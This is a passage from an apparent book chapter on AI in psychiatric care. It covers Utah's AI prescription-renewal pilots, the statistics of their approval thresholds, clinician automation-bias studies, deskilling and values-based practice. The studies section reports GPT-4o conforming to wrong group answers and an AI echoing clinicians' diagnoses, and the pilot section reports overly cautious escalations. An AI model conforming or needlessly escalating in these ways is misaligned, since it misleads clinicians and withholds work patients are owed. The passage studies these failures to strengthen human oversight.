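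These limits are sensible, but the escalation plan has a gap. According to TechRepublic, urgent cases should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days, which is far too long for someone who has just reported suicidal thoughts. Delays in less urgent cases could also do harm, because stopping venlafaxine suddenly often causes withdrawal symptoms. A clinic therefore needs someone on call to respond to dangerous answers, and a way to give patients a few days' supply while they wait.

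### What each stage can prove

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot with the state's licensing division, measures how often the AI agrees with reviewing clinicians. The last column below shows the highest true disagreement rate compatible with a pass, using the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

| Requests | When a clinician checks | Agreement needed | Most disagreements allowed | True rate could still be |
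|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Before the prescription goes out | Over 98% | 4 | About 4% |
| Next 1,000 | Afterwards | Over 99% | 9 | About 1.7% |
| All later requests | Monthly, in a random sample of 5% to 10% | No published figure | – | Depends on the sample |

Four disagreements in 250 requests is a rate of 1.6%, but an AI with a higher long-run rate can pass by luck. An AI that clinicians would disagree with 4% of the time in the long run has about a 3% chance of passing. The next table gives the chance of passing each check at several long-run rates, assuming that requests are independent.

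| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 4% | 3% | Almost none |

The check on 1,000 requests is much better at detecting a mediocre system, but it happens after patients have received their drugs. An AI with a true rate of 2% would pass the check on the first 250 almost half the time, and clinicians would then dispute about 20 of the next 1,000 renewals. If Legion could start a new batch of 250 after each failure, that AI would have an 82% chance of passing within three attempts.

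Serious harm is rarer than disagreement, so it takes many more cases to rule out. When nothing has gone wrong in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 3/*n*. With no serious harm in all 1,250 requests, the limit is

3 / 1,250 = 0.0024, or about 1 in 400

At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 240 patients seriously harmed. The true number might be zero, but the pilot could not show which figure is right. Even the 1 in 400 limit is too favourable to the AI, because a clinician checks the first 250 requests before release and would probably stop some harmful ones. The 1,000 renewals that go out unchecked could only rule out rates above about 1 in 330. Showing that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm would take about 30,000 renewals without a single case, and someone would have to follow up all those patients.

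The monthly samples are better at detecting common errors than rare ones. Suppose Legion handles 2,000 requests in a month and clinicians check 5% of them. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, the sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors. If the AI missed mania in two patients that month, the sample would include neither case about 90% of the time.

### What Doctronic's results show

Doctronic's agreement covers nearly 200 drugs for common conditions, so its patients and decisions differ from Legion's. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months, when physicians still reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining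 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these escalations overly cautious.

Overall concordance was about 85% (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69) if unnecessary escalations count as disagreements. If they don't, an AI can keep its score high by escalating every difficult case, which is safe for patients but saves clinicians less time.

The score also depends on how many physicians have to agree with the AI. Human Progress quotes a passage about the same results that puts agreement on recommended renewals at 97%, counting cases where at least one of two physicians approved. If two physicians reviewed every case and the 91% is an average over all their reviews, only one physician approved in about 12% of cases and neither approved in 3%. The physicians would then have agreed with each other in 88% of cases. This fits a State of Utah presentation, according to which clinicians agreed with the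 AI as often as with one another.

Legion's target of over 98% therefore looks surprisingly high. Its requests should be easier, with fewer drugs and no laboratory tests, so clinicians may well agree more often. But a reviewer who sees the AI's answer and approves it out of habit would also produce a high score. Any report of Legion's concordance should also include how often the clinicians agree with one another.

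The Doctronic data have other limits. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says the state also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later.

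### Why agreement is not correctness

If one request in 100 ought to be refused, a program that approved every request without asking any questions would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. It would have an 89% chance of passing Legion's first check, even though it would miss every patient in danger.

Utah's newer pilots partly deal with this problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes agreements that let AI treat conditions such as mild acne. Under these agreements, a company needs at least 95% concordance and must not miss any hard stops, and two independent physicians must approve each prescription before it goes out. The published summary of Legion's agreement has no separate target for hard stops. It should have one, but the target would mean little on its own because, if one patient in 100 has a dangerous symptom, the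 first 250 requests will contain only two or three such patients.

Even an AI with a perfect record on hard stops depends on what patients report. Suppose nobody found out about Joan's weeks of high energy at 29, and a doctor prescribed sertraline for depression. She improves, and after several months she asks Legion for a renewal. By now she is sleeping three hours a night and plans to open a chain of shops. She feels wonderful, so she answers that her mood is good, the drug works and she has no side effects. When the AI asks whether her energy is unusually high, she says no, because she thinks this is how being well feels.

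The AI renews Joan's sertraline, and a clinician who reads the same answers agrees. The pilot counts this as a success, although Joan is manic and the drug may be making her worse.

Other patients know that something is wrong and hide it. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that some may give whatever answers they think will get them their drug sooner. Patients can mislead a doctor too, but Kious thinks a chatbot may make it easier to keep changing answers until the request is approved. Arthur MacWaters, Legion's president, replied that the process does not rely on one self-reported answer and that pharmacists and clinicians provide further checks. Software could also escalate a request if the patient starts again and gives different answers. These measures help little when a patient tells the same false story throughout, because several answers from one person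 are not independent evidence.

A better audit would give the reviewer new information. Each month, a clinician could phone a random sample of patients whose prescriptions the AI had renewed, without first reading their answers. In Joan's case, the clinician would probably learn more from ten minutes of rapid, excited speech than from the whole questionnaire. The clinic could also record depression scores, hospital admissions and missed doses over the next three months, and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way. Randomly assigning patients to the two routes would make the comparison much stronger.

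### Does the pilot solve a real problem?

Utah bases its case on a shortage of clinicians. Most of its counties have too few mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care. The state argues that faster renewals will prevent gaps in treatment and let clinicians focus on patients with more complex needs.

Kious doubts that the pilot will help the people who most need care, because patients can use it only if a clinician has already diagnosed them and prescribed a drug. Kious adds that most psychiatrists will renew a stable patient's prescription free of charge and without an appointment. They hesitate when they are worried about the patient or the drug is risky, and the agreement excludes those cases.

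This objection is strong against the claim about access but weaker against the claim about time. Suppose 1,000 stable patients each need four renewals a year and a clinician spends five minutes on each renewal, or about 330 hours a year. If the AI escalated 28% of requests, as Doctronic's did, and clinicians audited a tenth of the rest, they would handle about 35% of all requests. That would save roughly 215 hours, enough for about 200 first appointments if the clinics used the time that way. A few patients would also benefit directly, such as someone whose doctor has just retired and who cannot find another before the tablets run out.

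A renewal is also a chance to notice that treatment should change. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, pointed out to Hart that some people do better on a lower dose or none, and that this takes active management. Kious worries that automation could keep people on drugs for longer than they need them. Legion's questions would add some contact where a psychiatrist now renews without speaking to the patient, and the six-month visit sets a minimum. But the AI can only renew or escalate, and being well is not a reason to escalate, so it could keep renewing a drug the patient no longer needs unless the clinician discusses stopping at a visit. The agreement could require that discussion after a year without symptoms.

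The usual prescriber may not know about these renewals. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacy professor David Nau raises the concern that other doctors would learn of a Doctronic renewal only if they looked for it. An automatic message to the prescriber would be a simple solution.

Critics also want more evidence before patients use these systems. Kious called the current state of the technology "a bit like alchemy" and asked for more openness and testing. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, objects that companies set their own benchmarks and study performance only after deployment. The state replies that it must approve the benchmarks, with advice from clinicians, and that it publishes every agreement. It also released Doctronic's unflattering figure for unnecessary escalations. Still, Legion's published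 agreement shows only that it must report monthly figures, and those figures should be published as routinely as the agreement.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They had learned of it only after the state signed the agreement, and argued that renewals require clinical reassessment. State officials refused, noting that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That was a fair reason to continue that stage, but not to move to the next one.

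Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns of scope creep, in which a tool gains new powers without the scrutiny it faced at the start. Legion Health describes its goal as "autonomous mental healthcare", and its chief executive called the pilot "the beginning of something much bigger than refills". Utah's programme has also grown quickly, adding three pilots in October, one of which includes first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, notes that the new pilots could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review.

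Within the existing pilots, however, the state has mostly tightened the rules. It removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Legion's list appears to be shorter than in April. The programme as a whole has expanded through separate agreements that anyone can read and oppose. The risk of unnoticed change is greater in the software, because a company can replace the underlying language model while the agreement stays the same.

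### Widening and withdrawing an AI's authority

Utah's rules, with some additions, suggest a procedure that a psychiatric service could use for other tasks as well.

| Step | Rule |
|---|---|
| Entry | Outside clinicians test the AI on at least 300 simulated patients with dangerous symptoms, some of whom hide them. The AI must miss none that a careful interviewer would find. |
| Full review | A clinician approves every decision before it takes effect. The service counts results separately for each group of drugs and for cases that needed a hard stop. |
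| Widening | The regulator decides, using every case since the start, including failed batches. Independent reviewers confirm the figures. |
| Stopping | A missed hard stop, a serious harm or too many disagreements pauses the AI at once. A new underlying model also sends it back to testing. |
| Way back | Clinicians take over all requests the same day and contact patients whom the same error may have affected. The AI must pass full review again before it regains any authority. |

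Catching all of 300 simulated dangers would indicate a true miss rate below about 1% for similar cases. Simulation tests hard stops far better than waiting for two or three real patients to need one, although real patients will conceal things in ways nobody simulated. The American College of Physicians opposes any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness.

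Counting each group of drugs separately follows Utah's change to Doctronic's agreement. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now needs 250 in each group. Legion's 250 requests, if spread evenly over five drugs, would include only 50 for each. Even with no disagreements in those 50, the true disagreement rate for that drug could still be about 6%.

A service can apply the stopping rule before a batch is complete, because a fifth disagreement among the first 250 requests, or a tenth among the next 1,000, makes a pass impossible. For a monthly audit of 100 cases, one reasonable rule would be to return to full review after four or more disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were 1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the service would return to full review after about three-quarters of monthly audits.

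In its newer pilots, Utah requires companies to report a severe adverse event to regulators within 24 hours and return to full physician review. They can do this only if enough clinicians are available. At 2,000 requests a month and five minutes each, full review takes about 167 hours a month, roughly one clinician's full-time work. A clinic that has cut that post because the AI was doing well could not withdraw the AI's authority without making patients wait for their drugs. A clinic should commit to keeping those hours in its staffing plan, or have a written agreement with another clinic to cover them, before it lets the AI release any prescription unchecked.

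## Checking the AI's work

Utah's pilot, like most uses of AI in psychiatry, relies on clinicians to notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested whether clinicians do this by giving them advice that contains deliberate errors.

### Antidepressant advice with planted errors

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a medical problem that made some drugs unsuitable. For example, one had heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which is a reason to avoid venlafaxine.

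Each clinician worked through 17 cases in random order, five of them without advice. The other twelve came with a recommendation that the researchers had scripted to look like the output of a machine-learning model. Eight recommendations named a drug that five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated among the best choices, and four named one they had rated a poor choice. Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a drug the experts considered best, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

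The recommendations also differed in the explanations that came with them. Some had no explanation, and some had only a statement that the model used the patient's diagnostic codes. Feature-based explanations listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly shaped the prediction. The last kind gave prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

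| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with advice, all twelve cases | 0.356 |
| The advice itself | 0.667 |
| Clinicians given correct advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians given wrong advice | 0.299 |
| Clinicians given wrong advice with a feature-based explanation | 0.262 |

On average, the advice made no difference to scores. Wrong advice lowered them significantly, while correct advice raised them by too little to be statistically significant. The two effects cancelled out because correct advice was twice as common.

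The clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although the experiment is best known as a warning about automation bias. If they had accepted every correct recommendation and used their own judgement for the rest, they would have scored about 0.79 (0.667 + 0.333 × 0.357). They fell short of this by 0.43, of which 0.41 came from correct advice they did not take (0.667 × 0.616) and only 0.02 from the harm done by wrong advice (0.333 × 0.058).

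Wrong advice pushed scores significantly below those without advice only when it came with the feature-based explanation. Scores with the other three kinds of explanation ranged from 0.298 to 0.327, close enough that the feature-based kind may not be worse. If it is, *When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021) offers a plausible reason. An explanation that mentions the patient's own history makes the model seem to have weighed the whole case as a clinician would, but the supposed model predicted only whether the patient would stay on the drug.

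Wrong advice also barely lowered the clinicians' confidence, which they rated at 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. A clinic therefore can't rely on reviewers to feel unsure and ask for help when the AI is wrong.

These results concern people and provide almost no evidence about today's models. The advice scored 0.667 because the researchers made one in three recommendations wrong, which is a high error rate for a product in use. They also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants couldn't learn how far to trust any one of them. A psychiatrist who uses one tool for months has that chance, and may come to trust it too much or too little.

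The sample and the scoring are also open to doubt. The researchers recruited clinicians through social media over two days and paid each with a $20 gift card. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not familiar with it at all. Picking one of the 24 rated drugs at random would be right about 4% of the time, so some of the "extremely familiar" group may not have read the cases carefully. McCradden adds that a choice of drug is rarely just right or wrong, because it depends on what the patient wants and can afford. Some of the choices scored as errors could therefore have been reasonable prescriptions.

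### Faulty advice from language models

Newer trials have used real language models, mostly with doctors outside psychiatry. The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

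Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians from faulty recommendations. Those given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the faulty set. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. Only three of the cases contained errors, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in those with errors was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

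The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulated study, wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. It adds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, which is worrying for psychiatry.

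Agreement with a wrong AI is not always automation bias, because doctors sometimes make the same mistake without seeing the AI's suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases, compared with 39% for doctors who had not seen it. The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the three authors works for the assistant's manufacturer.

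Overall, the doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (75% of consultations) than without it (62%). A tool that sometimes misleads people can still be worth having if it is right often enough.

Ordinary practice may also be less worrying than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a Chinese trial of the PreA chatbot, found little difference between the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report and those of doctors who had not, so the doctors evidently did not copy the report wholesale. But the researchers had not planted any errors, and doctors who barely glanced at the report would have produced the same result.

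Wrong advice from an AI can also lead clinicians to act in ways that make it seem right. In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians then gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them, whatever they thought of AI in general. Similarly, a psychiatrist could give an antidepressant longer to work than any other because an AI ranked it first, then credit the ranking when the patient improves.

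One countermeasure has worked in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from GPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw GPT-5.1's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating. The traffic light showed the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

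This is promising and cheap enough for most clinics. The trial probably overstates the benefit, though, because other models can recognise an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one caused by a gap in the record. If nobody asked Joan about mania, all three models would read the same incomplete history and might well accept the diagnosis of depression.

### Distrust of anything labelled AI

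Psychiatrists may also rate advice lower simply because it comes from AI. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, showed 83 psychiatrists and residents in Canada the notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a short summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told half of the participants that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and the other half that the patient's own psychiatrist had written them, although the text was identical.

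| Rating from 1 to 5 | "Written by a psychiatrist" | "Produced by AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.48 | 3.07 |
| Correct recommendations | 3.61 | 3.13 |
| Wrong recommendations | 1.86 | 1.75 |

Participants clearly preferred summaries and correct recommendations that were labelled as human, but not wrong recommendations, which both groups disliked. The preference was weaker when they judged a summary's accuracy, and not significant when they judged whether it included the important information. Maslej and colleagues suggest that people rely on a general impression of AI unless a question makes them look closely. That would be a reason for a review form to ask what the draft leaves out rather than how useful it is.

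Some of the preference was reasonable. A psychiatrist who has treated someone for months knows things that are not in the notes, so the psychiatrist's summary deserves a little more trust. The study also measured ratings rather than decisions, and attitudes may have changed in the three years since it appeared. But the results of Jacobs and colleagues, and the earlier evidence that doctors kept wrong answers despite correct AI advice, suggest that unwarranted distrust affects decisions too.

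In the same study, two of the four summaries were poor, including one that omitted the patient's side effects and serious stresses in her life. Participants had just read the full notes, yet they rated the poor summaries only 0.65 points lower on average than the good ones (2.95 versus 3.60). The difference between good and bad recommendations was 1.57 points. Psychiatrists readily spotted a bad recommendation, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working, but were much more forgiving of a summary with important facts missing. Most experiments with planted errors test only whether people follow false advice, not whether they notice missing information.

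### When the AI agrees with the clinician

A second opinion is of little use if it changes to match the first. Shoval and colleagues (2025), in *A controlled trial examining large language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, adapted a 1950s experiment in which people gave obviously wrong answers after hearing others do so. They gave GPT-4o three multiple-choice tasks: matching circles, identifying a brain tumour on a scan, and judging a child's mental state from a drawing of a house. In some runs, they first told it what five other people had answered. For the drawing, these were supposedly licensed psychiatrists.

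| Correct answers out of 10 | No other opinions | Five wrong opinions | Four wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching circles | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Brain tumour | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o conformed most on the psychiatric task, where the answer was least certain. One dissenting doctor was enough to restore its accuracy on the tumour task, but one dissenting psychiatrist made no difference on the psychiatric task.

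The experiment has serious limits. Ten runs of a task show how consistently a model responds to it, but not how it would respond to a range of patients. A drawing of a house is also weak evidence of depression, so it may be sensible for a model to defer to five psychiatrists who see nothing wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be less easily swayed. A clinic could check this by presenting the same cases with and without a colleague's opinion.

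*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the trial with 70 clinicians, provides better evidence from a more realistic setting. It compared cases in which a GPT-4 system went first with cases in which the system had already read the clinician's answers. The system was instructed to analyse each case independently. Its list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 3% of the cases examined when it went first, and in 48% when it had seen the clinician's answers.

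A psychiatrist who types "55-year-old man with treatment-resistant depression, what next?" has given the AI a diagnosis to agree with. Entering the findings without the diagnosis is safer. If a team agrees at a meeting that a patient has depression and tells the AI this before asking for its diagnosis, the AI's agreement adds almost no evidence.

### Losing the ability to check

Clinicians can catch an AI's errors only if they could do the task themselves. If they lost that ability by relying on the tool, which is known as deskilling, human review would weaken just as people came to depend on it.

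The main clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had started routinely using AI to spot them. In examinations without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth. The study had no control group, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that needs confirmation, which seems right.

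In mental health, the case is mostly argued by analogy. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, warns that psychologists who see an AI's diagnosis too early will stop forming their own hypotheses, and that trainees may never learn to. The article relies on the colonoscopy study, a survey of 666 members of the public in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking, and an experiment in which people who had written essays with AI wrote worse once they lost access to it. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the weaker critical thinking came first. Van Zyl takes the essay experiment as evidence of lasting changes in how the brain works, but the experiment can't establish that for experienced clinicians.

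For *Artificial intelligence in psychiatric care and education*, Poremski, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 staff at Singapore's national psychiatric hospital, who named fear of losing professional skills as one barrier to using AI. These were opinions, and the psychiatrists interviewed were not yet using decision support in their routine work, so they had little chance to observe any loss of skill.

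Psychiatrists might find deskilling harder to notice than other doctors. Hospitals already track a colonoscopist's detection rate, but no comparable figure would show that a psychiatrist had stopped following up when a patient gave a vague answer about high energy. The risk is probably greatest for history-taking, because trainees learn to recognise unusual answers by asking routine questions, which the AI can take over.

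### The CRITiCS proposal

Hider, Wright and Needle (2025), in *Clinical Reach into the Cognitive Space (CRITiCS)*, propose that clinicians should have "reach", the ability to examine and influence the AI's reasoning and not just approve its conclusion. The AI also has reach into the clinician's work, because people overlook things in long records.

Hider and colleagues focus on case formulation, an account of how one patient's problems developed and what keeps them going. Formulations draw on competing theories and can seldom be proved wrong, even in hindsight. The decisive fact may be a single sentence in years of notes, which they call a weak signal. Their framework sets out how far the psychiatrist's role and the AI's role should each extend in different parts of the work.

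| Part of the work | AI's reach | Clinician's reach |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's own processing | High | Low |
| The database of records and concepts it uses | High | Moderate |
| Case formulation | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Treatment planning | Low | High |
| Delivering treatment | Low | High |

In practice, a psychiatrist would ask the AI about its draft, about weak signals, and why something they expected to see is missing. The software would also show a confidence level. The proposal is conceptual and contains no data. Hider and colleagues leave open how much reach is enough and how to measure it.

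Questioning an AI produces more explanations, and these can make wrong advice more convincing, as may have happened with the feature-based explanations in the antidepressant experiment. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations marked on the images did not significantly reduce that loss.

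Citations can mislead in the same way. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a language-model system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. The 46 physicians answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

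| | Physician saw no supporting source | Physician saw at least one |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Checking the sources was useful on average. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The numbers are small, and the sources were not randomly assigned, so questions with misleading sources may also have been harder. The results still show that answering first does not protect a clinician from a wrong answer with a plausible reference.

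CRITiCS is therefore most useful if the psychiatrist asks the AI for facts they can check. A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any diagnosis, so "Why do you think this is depression?" is a less useful question than "Where does the record say that she has never been manic?", which has a definite answer. The psychiatrist still has to ask where the entry came from. If a family doctor wrote "no history of mania" without asking Joan, the AI can quote it accurately and still be wrong.

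### A procedure for reviewing AI advice

*From model failure to system harm* also describes recent work on what oversight requires beyond a clinician's presence. The reviewer needs enough knowledge to judge the output, enough mental space to think about it, the authority to reject it and a real opportunity to step in. The following procedure is meant to meet these needs, though the evidence for its steps varies.

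| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Record one's own view | Tested in internal medicine, with no overall gain in accuracy over seeing the AI's answer first |
| 2. See the advice, with its sources and a rating from other models | The rating raised scores in one randomised trial, as part of a package |
| 3. Settle disagreements by going back to the patient | Reasonable, but the trials used written or simulated cases |
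| 4. Insert known errors | Established as a research method; its value as a routine check is a reasonable assumption |
| 5. Limit cases per hour | Attention falls with fatigue and heavy caseloads, but this gives no specific limit |
| 6. Practise without the tool | The colonoscopy study suggests a need for it, not that it works |

**Recording one's own view.** Before reading the AI's answer, the psychiatrist can record their own in a line or two, such as "possible bipolar disorder, no current suicidal thoughts, would avoid an antidepressant alone". The case for this step is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did about as well overall as those who answered first, and scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI had read the answers of those who went first, which may have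 made its advice less useful to them. The trial did not compare two independent opinions, so the clinic should keep the psychiatrist's view hidden from the AI until both are complete.

Research outside psychiatry, which Maslej and colleagues cite, suggests that deciding before seeing an AI's advice can reduce reliance on wrong advice. Unless the psychiatrist also writes that first decision down, the clinic can't tell whether they agreed with the AI or simply accepted its answer.

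The screen should show which facts the AI used and which were missing. For a draft diagnosis of depression, "past mania: no information" is more useful than a paragraph arguing for the diagnosis. Warnings from other models can direct attention to doubtful cases, but the psychiatrist should still read the cases that raise no warning.

When the psychiatrist and the AI disagree, the psychiatrist works out what fact would settle the matter and finds it out. If the AI suggests that Joan has depression and the psychiatrist suspects bipolar disorder, somebody needs to ask Joan, or her sister with Joan's permission, about past mania. Rereading both arguments would only favour the better-written one. The clinic should also have a colleague assess a small random sample of the cases in which the psychiatrist and the AI agreed, since checking only disagreements would miss mistakes they both made.

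**Inserting known errors.** The clinic occasionally puts an error in a draft and records whether the reviewer catches it. Suppose it plants 30 errors in three months and reviewers catch 24, or 80%. If they also corrected 40 real errors in that time, there were probably about 50 in total (40 / 0.8), and they missed about 10. With only 30 planted errors, the true detection rate could be from 61% to 92%, so reviewers could have missed as few as 3 real errors or as many as 25.

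If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, this estimate will be too optimistic. Some should be omissions, such as a deleted sentence about past mania, because reviewers seem to be worst at noticing these. Staff should know that the clinic plants errors, and the software must restore the correct text as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that no planted error can reach a patient's record or a pharmacy.

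**Limiting cases per hour.** Six minutes may be enough to review a routine prescription renewal but far too little for a new diagnosis. A clinic can plant errors in the AI's work, compare how many reviewers catch at different speeds, and set the limit where detection starts to fall.

A limit on pace need not cancel out the time that AI saves. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading cut the scan-reading workload by 44% and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Radiologists can check screening results against biopsies and later scans, whereas psychiatrists have to rely more on planted errors and patient follow-up.

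To practise without the tool, a psychiatrist could do one clinic session in ten with the AI switched off, and a supervisor could observe a few of these sessions each year. It is best to start measuring unaided performance before the tool arrives, to provide a baseline. Trainees should learn to take a full history and write a formulation unaided before they use AI for either.

A clinic should first use the results of planted-error tests to change how the work is organised. If a psychiatrist misses half of the errors when checking fifteen cases an hour but catches nearly all of them at six, the clinic needs to change the schedule before it retrains the psychiatrist.

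## Agreeing on the values behind the advice

Planted errors test whether a reviewer notices false or missing facts. But a recommendation can have every fact right and still be aimed at something the patient does not want. Peter's list of antidepressants put escitalopram first because the developers had chosen remission as the goal. If they had chosen staying alert while driving, the order might have been different.

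A clinic and its software share values, in a practical sense, when the software's targets, thresholds and instructions serve the goals that the patient and clinician have agreed on. This applies whether or not software can care about anything, as a colleague does. People choose these settings, so a clinic can ask who chose them and why.

### Where psychiatric values collide

*Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* (Deveci and Ekmekci, 2026) includes autonomy, privacy, avoiding harm, truthfulness and fidelity to the patient among its core principles, but psychiatrists often cannot follow all of them at once.

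| Value | What it requires | How it can collide with another value in Joan's care |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Joan decides about her own treatment | She is manic and refuses the treatment that would protect her |
| Least restriction | The mildest measure that keeps her safe | Staff would feel safer if she were in hospital |
| Confidentiality | What she discloses stays private | Her sister could warn of a relapse, but Joan forbids contact |
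| Honesty | The psychiatrist tells her what they think and why | Hearing that software has flagged her might destroy her trust |
| Continued care | She keeps her psychiatrist even if she rejects advice | Other patients are waiting for the appointment |

Services do not always practise the values they profess. In *Establishing standards of care for forensic mental health*, an international panel with knowledge of services for mentally ill offenders widely endorsed recovery and the involvement of patients and families. Their comments showed that minimising risk, public safety and professionals' ideas of a patient's best interests limited how far services acted on these values. A model trained on such a service's past decisions would learn the values the service practised, even where they differed from its stated ones.

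### Values-based practice

The British psychiatrist and philosopher Bill Fulford developed a method for making decisions when reasonable people want different things. Fulford (2008) presents it in *Values-Based Practice* as a complement to evidence-based practice. Joan can learn from the evidence how much lithium lowers the risk of another manic episode, but she can't learn from it how much tremor to accept in return.

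In *Neuroscience and Values*, Fulford contrasts two attitudes to such differences. The "values-out" approach tries to keep values out of diagnosis and treatment, or at least to reach a consensus on them. The "values-in" approach accepts that people's values differ and works with those differences. Fulford prefers the second, partly because psychiatry has a history of abuse and a consensus can easily become enforced. This is a good argument against shipping one default setting to thousands of clinics, which would impose a consensus that nobody had discussed.

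The method relies on a good process and does not fix the right outcome in advance. Clinicians find out what matters to each person, notice their own values, and look for a decision everyone can live with even if they still disagree. The method excludes values that are incompatible with mutual respect, such as racism. *Navigating the ethical complexities of severe and enduring (longstanding) eating disorders* applies it to one of psychiatry's most contested areas. In this approach, clinicians ask patients and their families about their values, give these priority alongside the clinicians' own, and then bring in the best evidence.

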